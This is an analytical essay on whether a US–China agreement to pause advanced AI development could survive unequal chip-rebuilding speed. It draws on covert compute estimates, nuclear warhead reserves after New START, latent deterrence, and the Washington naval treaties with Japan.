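An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, the follower's safety research otherwise produces half as much as the leader's, and making the two equal cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

The same cut to the risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This lowers the temptation to cheat and raises what both sides will pay for monitoring, so the pause can hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Each further percentage-point cut in risk adds about two months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

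This remedy makes staying in the agreement worth more to both governments, including the weaker one, without slowing the follower down or moving chips or control between the two countries.

### How large could a secret project be?

In Gan's scenario, the follower breaks out with a national programme, but a real cheater might have to use only the chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through data centres and sales records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who helped with the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with someone who co-wrote the plan, say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

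A competent Chinese project would probably hide less than the untraceable 1.5%. One member of the team gives a median estimate that it would hide 0.5% of the world's computing. A colleague thinks an American project could hide about as much, though the team has studied that case less. In the plan's scenario of Chinese cheating, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research.

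Hiding that many chips is conceivable. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought more than that into China by the end of 2025. But getting chips past American customs is easier than hiding them from inspectors inside China who can check power use and interview staff.

The team expects such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even though the pause in the scenario begins only about a year short of superintelligence. That estimate is more plausible under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A project with 0.5% of the computing power would work at about 7% of the speed, so a year's work would take about 14 years. New algorithms could shorten that a great deal, particularly if the agreement required companies to publish them.

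If both countries had destroyed their declared chips, though, half a million hidden H100-equivalents might be the largest working stock in the world.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of winning, because it would have to stay hidden and still move fast enough. It concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth trying. A reader replied that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. But if inspectors found the project, the Americans would probably restart, and China would lose the slowdown it had wanted.

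The plan's authors worry more about the agreement breaking down openly than about secret cheating. One of them estimates a 50% chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Astral Codex Ten cites as precedents the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before lapsing in 2026, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years. Another author puts the risk from covert projects at about 20%, including cases where a project comes close enough to winning to force the others out of the deal. That author expects a breakdown to be slightly less bad than a successful secret project, but so much more likely that it is the greater risk overall.

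## Would the faster rebuilder accept deeper limits, and would the slower one agree?

A government that can rebuild quickly has good reason to accept deep limits, because it would soon get back whatever it gave up. The slower government has good reason to refuse them, because once both sides have given up their stocks, the balance between them depends on how fast each can rebuild. American and Russian negotiators argued about this for decades over nuclear warheads. They still reached agreements, partly because both sides kept large forces and neither could rebuild much faster than the other, whereas the gap in rebuilding speed is far wider for AI chips.

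### What speed is worth in a negotiation

Herman Kahn feared that a country able to rearm faster might attack to stay ahead, but he also thought the ability to rearm quickly could make treaties easier to sign. Every treaty has loopholes, and a government that can respond quickly to cheating has less to fear from them. Its rival also has less reason to cheat, since cheating would probably start a race against a faster opponent. Ford finds similar reasoning in a 1990 paper by two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, who called a proven ability to produce a weapon "a product in its own right". They argued that a country with that ability could safely keep fewer finished weapons.

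The effect could be large for AI chips. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If an agreement had destroyed all of these chips but left the factories alone, the United States would have lost seven times as many as China. But at 2026 output, and with the start-up delays used earlier, it could replace its whole stock in about 10 months. China would need about three years to replace its own, or almost two if Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold each year. An American president who trusted these figures might see the destruction of chips as a year's interruption.

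The faster government might also keep some power to deter while its chips were gone. Political scientists call this latent deterrence. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, describes three ways a country that is able to make nuclear weapons can deter others without making any. It can threaten to build them, as Spain did in 1973 when it showed Henry Kissinger a study of how quickly it could do so. It can warn that in a war it would build a bomb and use it. Or, if it is very close to having a bomb, it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. A government with idle chip factories could make similar threats about AI.

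Fuhrmann draws on 20 case studies and statistical models. Countries that could make bomb material but weren't racing for a bomb had fewer crises, and their adversaries were less likely to arm. Countries with the same technology and a determined weapons programme were less reliably protected and more likely to be attacked. In his August 2026 reassessment, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, he named three conditions for success: the means to make bomb material, an ability to reassure others, and stakes high enough to make the threat believable. He still thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are especially well placed.

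Iran is the hardest test so far. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of the 2023–2025 Middle East conflict, finds that Iran arguably met the conditions. It could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and its officials threatened for the first time to build one if enemies crossed certain lines. The threat seems to have restrained the United States at first. During 2024, as Iran's other defences weakened, its leaders came to see the nuclear programme as something they had to protect. Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

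Fuhrmann's theory can accommodate this result. Two months before the attack, he had written that an attack was more likely because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. But if latent deterrence depends on what an enemy believes, negotiators can't easily tell in advance whether it will work.

China and the United States would keep their nuclear weapons under an AI agreement, so neither would be as exposed as Iran, but reassuring the other side would still be difficult. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a country very close to a bomb can make believable threats but struggles to make believable promises. The United States would be in that position with AI. Chinese leaders would believe that it could restart chip production but would have little reason to trust a promise not to.

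A delayed threat also deters less than an immediate one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter from Fuhrmann's book, explains that an attacker may hope to win, or to destroy the factories, before the punishment arrives. If AI progress were very fast, ten months would be a long time to wait for a deterrent. The chapter also acknowledges that nobody can readily test how latent deterrence would work in a disarmed world, since all the evidence comes from countries that lacked the bomb while others had it.

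### Why equal cuts can favour the faster side

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 units of some weapon. One can make 100 a month and the other 25. They cut their stocks to the same level, the agreement fails, and both rebuild for six months.

| Each side keeps | Faster side after six months | Slower side after six months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,150 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 650 | 1.7 to 1 |
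| 100 | 700 | 250 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 600 | 150 | 4 to 1 |

The agreement treats the two countries identically in every row, and the faster rebuilder always ends up 450 units ahead. But its relative advantage grows as the cuts get deeper. If the cuts leave nothing, the ratio of the two countries' totals after rebuilding equals the ratio of their monthly output.

Whether the slower country should mind depends on how many units it needs. If 200 are enough to deter any attack, then in the top two rows it is safe from the first day. If both sides cut to zero, it needs eight months to reach 200 while its rival needs two, so it is exposed for six months. For AI, the equivalent number might be the amount of computing power needed to train a dangerous model, which nobody knows.

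Kenneth Waltz thought countries that relied on rebuilding would have to "worry incessantly" about falling behind their rivals in rebuilding speed. Kahn preferred not to cut too far, because a large force makes cheating matter less. Fifty hidden warheads add 5% to a force of 1,000, but would be a monopoly if no other country had any. Ford adds that a country with weak conventional forces might want its nuclear weapons back even if its rivals would rebuild theirs too. Such a country might reject deep cuts even if it could rebuild quickly.

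China would do badly under an agreement that destroyed chips but left the factories running. The United States has about seven times as many chips now, but Nvidia's monthly output is about 26 times Huawei's. Chinese negotiators would have reason to prefer a shallower agreement that left the chips in place, or a deeper one that also closed the factories, under which the American advantage is much less certain.

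### How warhead reserves shaped the nuclear treaties

Long-range missiles can carry several warheads each. When treaties lowered the number of warheads, the United States kept many of its missiles but moved some of their warheads into storage. Crews could later put them back, which specialists call uploading.

The Clinton administration adopted this as a policy in 1994 under the name "lead and hedge". The United States would lead in reductions but keep spare warheads and missiles to carry them in case relations with Russia worsened. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories that could make new ones. The Obama administration said in 2010 that restored factories would allow further cuts in the reserve. Ford, who had presented the policy abroad for the Bush administration, takes this as a sign that the ability to rebuild already helps governments disarm.

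The treaty limit on deployed strategic warheads fell 74%, from 6,000 under the 1991 START treaty to 1,550 under New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This is weak evidence that the reserve made the cuts possible, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States and Russia would probably have cut their forces anyway.

When American officials had to choose between keeping finished nuclear warheads and relying on a promise of future production, they kept the warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and deploys about 1,770, so it has more in storage than deployed. An American government might make the same choice with AI chips and insist on storing them.

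Russian officials objected to this approach from the 1990s. START II, signed in 1993, would have made Russia scrap its largest land-based missiles, while the United States could meet much of its quota by taking warheads off missiles it kept. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a START III should include the destruction of warheads, partly to prevent rapid increases later, but the two governments never concluded that treaty. In the talks that led to the Moscow Treaty of 2002, Russian officials asked unsuccessfully for irreversible cuts, and the treaty put no limit on stored warheads. Russia still signed; it was going to retire many ageing missiles regardless, and it gained a binding treaty that treated it as an equal.

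### Who could reload faster today

New START limited each side to 700 deployed launchers and 800 in total, partly to prevent a quick expansion, but it didn't limit warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each side could add. The stockpile figures for Russia come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

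| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deployed | about 1,770 | about 1,796 |
| Warheads stored | about 1,930 | about 810 long-range and 1,794 shorter-range |
| Could add on land-based missiles | about 400 | about 400 |
| Could realistically add on submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Available for bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The bomber row overlaps with the first two, because some of these weapons are already at bomber bases and count as deployed. Bombers are the quickest to load, and the United States could load its own in days or weeks. Submarines would take many months, because each one has to return to port. Changing the warheads on every Russian land-based missile could take several years. Only about half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one.

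Counting only missiles, the United States could add about 200 more warheads than Russia, which is roughly a tenth of what each side now deploys. If both sides uploaded fully, the American lead would be about 7%. If each side had first cut its deployed force to 300 and kept the same reserves, the lead would be about 21%. The treaties never required cuts that deep, which probably helps explain why Russian negotiators could accept the American reserve.

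The reserves are less equal than the missile slots. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia could in theory raise its deployed force by up to 60%, but its 810 stored long-range warheads are enough for only about 45%. Russia also has far more short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty limits. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called this an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States in February.

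Russia probably has the advantage in making new warheads. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium cores in 1989. Congress later required a capacity of 80 a year by 2030, and the agency in charge has said it will miss that date. Russia kept its production lines running because its warheads need rebuilding more often. American estimates of Russian capacity range from hundreds of cores a year to more than a thousand, though outsiders can't check them.

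The United States would probably lead for the first year or two of a race, and Russia might lead after the American reserve ran out, so neither government had to accept being slower at every stage. China, by contrast, is behind the United States in both chip stocks and chip output, and could expect to gain ground only if the race were long or the factories had closed.

### What happened when the limits ended

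New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but let the treaty lapse, calling it a "badly negotiated deal" that Russia was grossly violating, according to NIPP (2026), an American nuclear policy institute. Russia had stopped implementing the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023.

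American officials treated the reserve as a source of strength. The day after the treaty ended, DiNanno said the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that the president could order into use. The Air Force then said it was ready to put more warheads on its missiles and make all 76 of its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

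Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, gave the Senate a different assessment. She warned that Russia could pull ahead with a "rapid upload campaign" if the United States ignored its offer and began to expand. Even after decades of inspections and data exchanges, American experts disagreed about which country would be ahead in the first months of a race. Estimates of AI rebuilding speed would be based on much less evidence.

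So far, neither the United States nor Russia appears to have raced. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said in February that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) reported that in July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the Americans claimed a "free hand" but said they were not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads. His statement is fairly good evidence about the United States, since a Russian diplomat had every reason to accuse it of more. Outside estimates of Russian forces are less certain now that the data exchanges have ended.

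The two governments haven't replaced the treaty either. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's report for Russian state media (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

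These ten months are mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because two rivals that could expand quickly, with no treaty to stop them, have mostly waited. But each still has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so a few hundred more on the other side would hardly change its safety. We can therefore learn little from this period about what governments would do after cuts to zero.

### American objections

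For American officials, the main drawback of a deep agreement would be losing the American lead in AI, and the AI Futures Project's plan would give up much of that lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by offering its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. He thinks these are the concessions American leaders would be most likely to refuse.

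American companies would also lose far more property than Chinese ones. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for one H100, America's 14 million H100-equivalents would be worth more than $400 billion and China's 2 million about $60 billion. Newer chips provide the same computing for less money, so the true American figure is lower. The American owners could go to court and lobby Congress, and a formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Friedman points out that an American president can't simply command the laboratories and data centres, as the plan seems to assume.

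The insurance argument also depends on American access to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for security guarantees, technology access and exemptions of their own. Chips stored in the United States would be more dependable than foreign factories, and American negotiators would probably push hard to keep them.

### Chinese objections

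Chinese officials have often objected to limits that would fix their country in an inferior position. In 1963, a little over a year before its first nuclear test, the Chinese government denounced the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere as a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, about two months after its own last test. The timing suggests it was willing to accept a limit once it had what it needed.

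China still rejects numerical limits on its nuclear forces. On the day New START expired, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia, so it would not join disarmament talks for the time being. The disarmament ambassador Shen Jian added that the two larger powers had to cut first. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that this reasoning weakens as China's arsenal grows. It recommends talks on equal caps for all three powers on particular weapons, which would let China build up to the ceiling.

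China's official position, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, is that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A cap that left American companies with seven times as much computing would be hard to reconcile with that text, as would a treaty that kept American chip controls in place.

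Chinese experts are divided about AI risk, as American ones are. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, replied that the greatest insecurity would come from not developing the technology. A year later, several leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted governments to register large training runs.

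Rules of this kind would apply equally to a leader and a follower. They would not freeze the ranking the way a halt to training or a cap on chips might, so they would probably be easier for the Chinese government to accept. But they would do less to slow a race, since both countries could keep adding chips.

### Whether one agreement could satisfy both

Friedman thinks the concessions that would win over one government would repel the other. Chinese leaders would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment", while American leaders would see one that let China catch up as surrender. He also thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI they controlled to stronger AI they had to share with foreign inspectors.

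This objection is strong if both governments care mainly about their relative power. It is weaker if they fear superintelligence enough to accept second place, but neither government currently talks that way.

Differences in expectations could also make room for an agreement. Chinese leaders who expected their chip industry to grow might accept an unequal cap for ten years if it didn't restrict their factories. American leaders who expected their lead to last might accept the same terms. One side would be wrong, and the agreement would come under strain when both learned which side it was. Japan's navy accepted unequal limits in 1922 and came to resent them.

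The Chinese government could also wait to sign a halt to training until its best models had nearly caught up with American ones, as its decision on nuclear testing suggests it might. Its models are now three to eight months behind, so the wait might be short, but by then the American government would have little lead left to give up.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He thinks the larger problem is giving governments a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes, which better monitoring can't do even when it detects violations.

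## What happened when naval rivals with unequal shipyards limited their fleets?

Between 1922 and 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan kept to treaty limits on their largest warships. American industry could build ships far faster than Japan's, and both governments knew it. The United States gave up more half-built ships than any other country and stayed within the limits to the end. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and seven years later its navy attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

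### The bargain of 1922

At the time, navies measured their strength mainly in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. In 1916 Congress had approved a programme to make the American fleet as strong as any in the world. Japan's navy planned to have eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain was preparing to build at least eight capital ships in response. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared a repeat of the naval race with Germany before 1914, according to the essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994).

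The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing that everyone stop building. He offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, including 15 still under construction on which the government had already spent more than $330 million. Most informed observers had assumed the Americans would insist on finishing the ships they had started.

The treaty of February 1922 set these limits:

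| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship that it had hurried to complete. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise allowed the United States to finish two ships and Britain to build two new ones, in exchange for scrapping more old ones. The United States still abandoned 13 unfinished capital ships, two of which became aircraft carriers.

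The treaty left the shipyards alone, so it resembled an AI agreement that destroys chips but leaves the fabs intact, except that every country kept a large fleet.

### Why the faster builder accepted deep cuts

President Warren Harding wasn't sure that Congress would go on paying for the 1916 programme. John Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, argues that Harding aimed the offer to limit fleets at Congress as much as at foreign governments. If Britain and Japan refused it, the programme's critics would lose their best argument. A month before the conference, Harding told a journalist that the United States would race the other powers if they wouldn't agree. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, didn't believe for a moment that they would.

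Harding could risk such an offer because the United States expected to win the race that would follow a refusal. The United States also benefited from acceptance, because it got a fleet equal to Britain's and well ahead of Japan's without paying to complete the programme, and Britain ended its 20-year-old alliance with Japan.

Historians disagree about how much the Americans sacrificed. Bruce Berkowitz, an arms control analyst, argued that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending anyway. Maurer disagrees, noting that Harding had campaigned for a big navy. He estimates that after another year of work, seven more of the American ships would have been over half finished and harder to abandon. Scrapping the ships was a real loss, but nobody can know whether Congress would have paid to finish them all.

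Admiral David Beatty, the head of the British navy, expected a long pause in battleship building to run down Britain's shipyards and leave the country unable to rearm quickly when the pause ended. Lloyd George's government accepted that risk to save money. American yards didn't start another battleship until 1937.

### Why Japan accepted 60%

Since 1907, Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defenders. They therefore expected to win with 7 ships for every 10 American ones, which would make the Americans 43% stronger, and to lose with 6, which would make them 67% stronger.

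The two leading Japanese admirals at Washington disagreed about naval limits. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, had designed the plan for 16 capital ships but knew Japan couldn't afford it. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". He thought national defence depended on industry and commerce as well as ships, and that its essence was to avoid war with America through diplomacy. He also saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

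Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, agreed that American industry was much stronger, but he argued that this was why Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime. The United States needed few warships before a war because its factories could start building them as soon as one began, and Japan's couldn't. He thought Japan had a right to equality and that accepting 70% of the American fleet's size was already a concession. This is the usual objection to proportional cuts from the side that rebuilds more slowly.

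The minister, Katō Tomosaburō, overruled him and accepted 60%. In return, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, he demanded a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam, where an American fleet would have needed docks and fuel to fight near Japan. It exempted Hawaii and left Britain free to build up its base at Singapore. The American and British governments gave up little, because neither wanted to pay for stronger bases in the western Pacific. The freeze meant that Japan would dominate those waters at the start of any war.

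Both admirals were partly right. The treaty gave Japan a better fleet ratio than a long building race would have, as Japanese planners' forecasts showed in 1941. But it did not limit American industry in wartime.

### How the compromise came apart

Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and his rival's supporters gained influence in the naval staff. A new defence policy that year described a clash with the United States as inevitable. But moderates remained, and in 1928 a navy committee under Nomura Kichisaburō concluded that the treaty was on the whole to Japan's advantage, because Japan was so much weaker that it gained from holding the Americans to a fixed ratio.

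The Washington treaty set no total limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so countries built more of them. At the 1927 Geneva conference, Japanese delegates were ready to accept a 65% ratio in cruisers and destroyers, but their superiors in Tokyo refused. An American admiral had warned the Japanese that if they didn't accept 60%, the United States would use its unlimited wealth to get its way in a naval race. The conference failed because the Americans and British couldn't agree.

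The London treaty of 1930 came close to meeting Japan's demands. It gave Japan just under 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall. Japan's limit for heavy cruisers was 60%, but the Americans agreed to delay building three of theirs so that Japan would stay above 70% until 1936. The treaty also allowed Japan and the United States 52,700 tons of submarines each, although Japan's navy wanted 78,000.

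The naval staff treated this as a defeat. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes a violent clash within the navy over it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, was shot by a gunman in November 1930 and later died of his wounds. A later navy minister forced out many of the officers who had supported limits.

In 1934 the Japanese navy demanded a drastic revision of the Washington system of naval limits. Japan wanted limits equal to those of the United States and Britain, which both refused. In December 1934 the Japanese government gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, calls Japan's rejection of arms control a decisive step towards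 the Pacific War.

Japan abandoned the treaty limits even though they held back the United States, which could build ships faster. One reason was that the United States hadn't built all the ships the treaties allowed. By Katō Kanji's count, Japan's tonnage in smaller warships had already reached 74% of the American tonnage by 1930. If Congress kept neglecting the navy, Japan could gain ground without a treaty. National pride also mattered, as did Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931, which had set it against the other treaty powers.

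### A race that Japan could lead only briefly

After neglecting the navy, Congress in March 1934, before Japan gave notice, authorised a programme to build up to the treaty limits. In 1938 it approved a fleet about 20% larger. In July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany, it approved a further increase of about 70%, including 18 aircraft carriers and 115 destroyers.

Japan had started sooner. By 1940 it had more than a million tons of warships and a stronger navy than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined, according to *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter by the US Army historian Morton. But its lead in the Pacific would last only until the new American ships arrived.

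Japanese planners worked out how quickly the balance would change. The table combines figures from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar account of the Japanese navy's planning, with the 1942 ratio from Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009).

| Year | Japan's fleet as a share of the whole American fleet | Expected aircraft output, Japanese navy | Expected aircraft output, United States |
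|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | not given | not given |
| 1942 | 65% | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | more than 100,000 |

The American aircraft figures include army planes, which could fight over the sea, while Japan's army planes could not.

The navy doubted that Japan could build even 200,000 tons of warships a year, and put the maximum at 300,000. It thought the United States could build more than three times as much, or five to six times as much by also converting merchant ships. At the end of 1941, the United States had more than 1.9 million tons under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000.

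If Japan had a million tons in service and that was 70% of the American total, the United States had about 1.43 million. Adding the ships on order gives Japan 1.32 million tons and the United States 3.33 million, so Japan's fleet falls to roughly 40% of the American total. That is between the planners' estimates for 1943 and 1944. As in the earlier example of equal cuts, the longer both sides build, the closer the ratio of their fleets gets to the ratio of their output.

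Japan had therefore reached the 70% it had wanted since 1907, and expected to lose it within a year.

### How much the closing window counted in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and couldn't win. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, which put its forces within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response. He had meant to let some oil through, but according to Record, officials refused every licence, which cut off about 80% of Japan's oil supply. Its oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a war. The Americans wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before trade resumed.

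The fleet forecast and the oil shortage both favored going to war early. On November 1 the navy minister, Shimada Shigetarō, told the government that the navy had a good chance in the opening battles at the present ratio, but that he had no confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. He added that if talks went on and then failed, Japan would have to fight at a great disadvantage. Four days later the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, argued against waiting because Japan couldn't keep up in an arms race, especially in aircraft, and the Americans were strengthening the Philippines. He also said that the weather would soon get worse for landings and that by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union as well.

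The order of events suggests that the shrinking naval ratio affected when Japan fought more than whether it fought. Japan did not attack when Congress approved the largest building programme in July 1940. A year later, its leaders were still debating whether to advance north against the Soviet Union or south. They settled on war with the United States only after the oil embargo. Even then, according to Morton, the naval chief of staff, Nagano Osami, first advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the Americans.

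The ratio probably mattered more to the decision to attack the United States. Japan needed the Dutch oil fields, not Hawaii or the Philippines. But naval leaders believed that war with Britain would bring in the Americans anyway, and that it was better to start that war while Japan's fleet was 70% the size of the American fleet than to wait until the American fleet had grown and the ratio was 30%.

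Scholars disagree about how to describe this choice. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the US Navy's wartime history, called it "a strategic imbecility". The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks it was rational, in the sense that Japan's leaders weighed two repugnant alternatives for months and chose between them. Akira Iriye emphasises the oil embargo, which he thinks turned a vague situation into a stark choice between war and retreat. Ian Kershaw gives more weight to honour, since no faction in Tokyo would give up the empire in China. Record thinks Japan's aggression was the root cause of the war, but that the embargo pushed its leaders towards fighting sooner rather than later.

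Sadao Asada and Maurer disagree about why Japan broke with the naval treaties. Asada traces the break to the quarrel between the two Katōs, and so to the terms of 1922. Maurer puts more weight on the Depression and the conflict in China, which would have strained any agreement. He thinks Britain and the United States made a serious mistake in the 1930s by trying to preserve the system instead of treating its collapse as a signal to build. If he is right, a state that can build quickly may still lose years by delaying construction.

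### What the two builders did

The American record is evidence against the expectation that the faster rebuilder breaks out first. The United States scrapped ships it could have finished, left part of its allowance unused for over a decade and passed its largest building acts only after Japan had withdrawn. However, it used its industrial strength as a threat in negotiations. Distance and public reluctance to spend probably restrained it at least as much as the treaty did, so a government with fewer of these restraints might behave differently.

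Japan's record fits the earlier argument that the slower side is under more pressure to move first. Its navy resisted the limits, its government withdrew from them, and its forces attacked when their relative strength was near its peak. But Japan withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed, and five years passed before it attacked, so the end of the limits did not cause the war by itself.

The United States put Japan under this pressure without threatening an attack. Its 1940 programme was largely a response to Germany's victories in Europe, but Japanese admirals could also see from it when their best chance would end. Similar pressure could arise if the United States expanded its AI chip production because of a third country and China's leaders saw the production forecasts.

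Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did not gain it a lasting advantage. The United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war and Japan built 589, according to Record, though the American total probably includes many small craft. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack, had warned that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence about the years after that. A side that builds more slowly can attack even when it sees that it will probably lose, if its leaders think the alternative is certain decline.

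### Where the parallel with AI is weak

Warships took years to build. Even in wartime, the first of the new American fleet carriers took about 20 months to build and bring into service, and battleships took longer. Japan could forecast its position three years ahead because the ships were already on order. Chips take months to make, and better algorithms can suddenly make existing chips more useful, so governments would have much less warning that a window of opportunity was closing.

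Ships were also easy to count, because a battleship spent years in a dock that foreign attachés could try to watch, whereas half a million chips could sit in ordinary buildings. But governments could count a rival's ships without knowing how powerful they were. Japan hid the true size of its *Yamato* battleships and their guns, which were larger than those on any American battleship.

The biggest difference between the naval rivalry and the AI one is supply. American yards built American warships with American steel, so Japan had no way to stop their production. It had to attack the finished fleet and hope the Americans would tire of the war. American AI chips come mostly from factories abroad, which China could try to disrupt if it were slower to rebuild.

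China's position also differs from Japan's. Japan's fleet was 70% the size of America's, while China is much further behind in AI chips, so Chinese leaders may never think their relative strength in AI is high enough to gamble on. American chip controls resemble the oil embargo in that they make a rival's industry depend on American permission, but they are far less severe. Japan's navy would have stopped moving within two years without oil, but China's economy and armed forces can keep running without the best AI chips.

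## Can the terms of a deal offset unequal speed?

Treaty terms could make unequal rebuilding speed matter less, but none proposed so far would remove the difference. Some would preserve the American advantage, and others would work only if a government carried out a threat that also hurt its own country. The most detailed attempt is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

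### Reserves to fall back on

Under Plan A, both countries would hold back the most dangerous AI research but keep building chips. If the deal then failed, they would race with far more computing power than they have now. To prevent this, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants both countries to return to roughly where they stood before the deal by destroying the data centres they built during it, as he explained in a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of use and safe from destruction, to start again from.

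Forethought sets out how the plan would divide the world's computing:

| | Share of computing in use, 2040 | Share of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Other countries | 45% | 12% |
| American computing per unit of Chinese | 1.75 | 10 |

The reserves are split in the same proportions as computing was before the deal, so a collapse would take the American lead in computing from less than two to one back to ten to one. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing, so American research would go from about 1.3 times as fast as China's to about 3.2 times. The reserves would restore the faster rebuilder's advantage, which might persuade an American president to sign and a Chinese leader to refuse.

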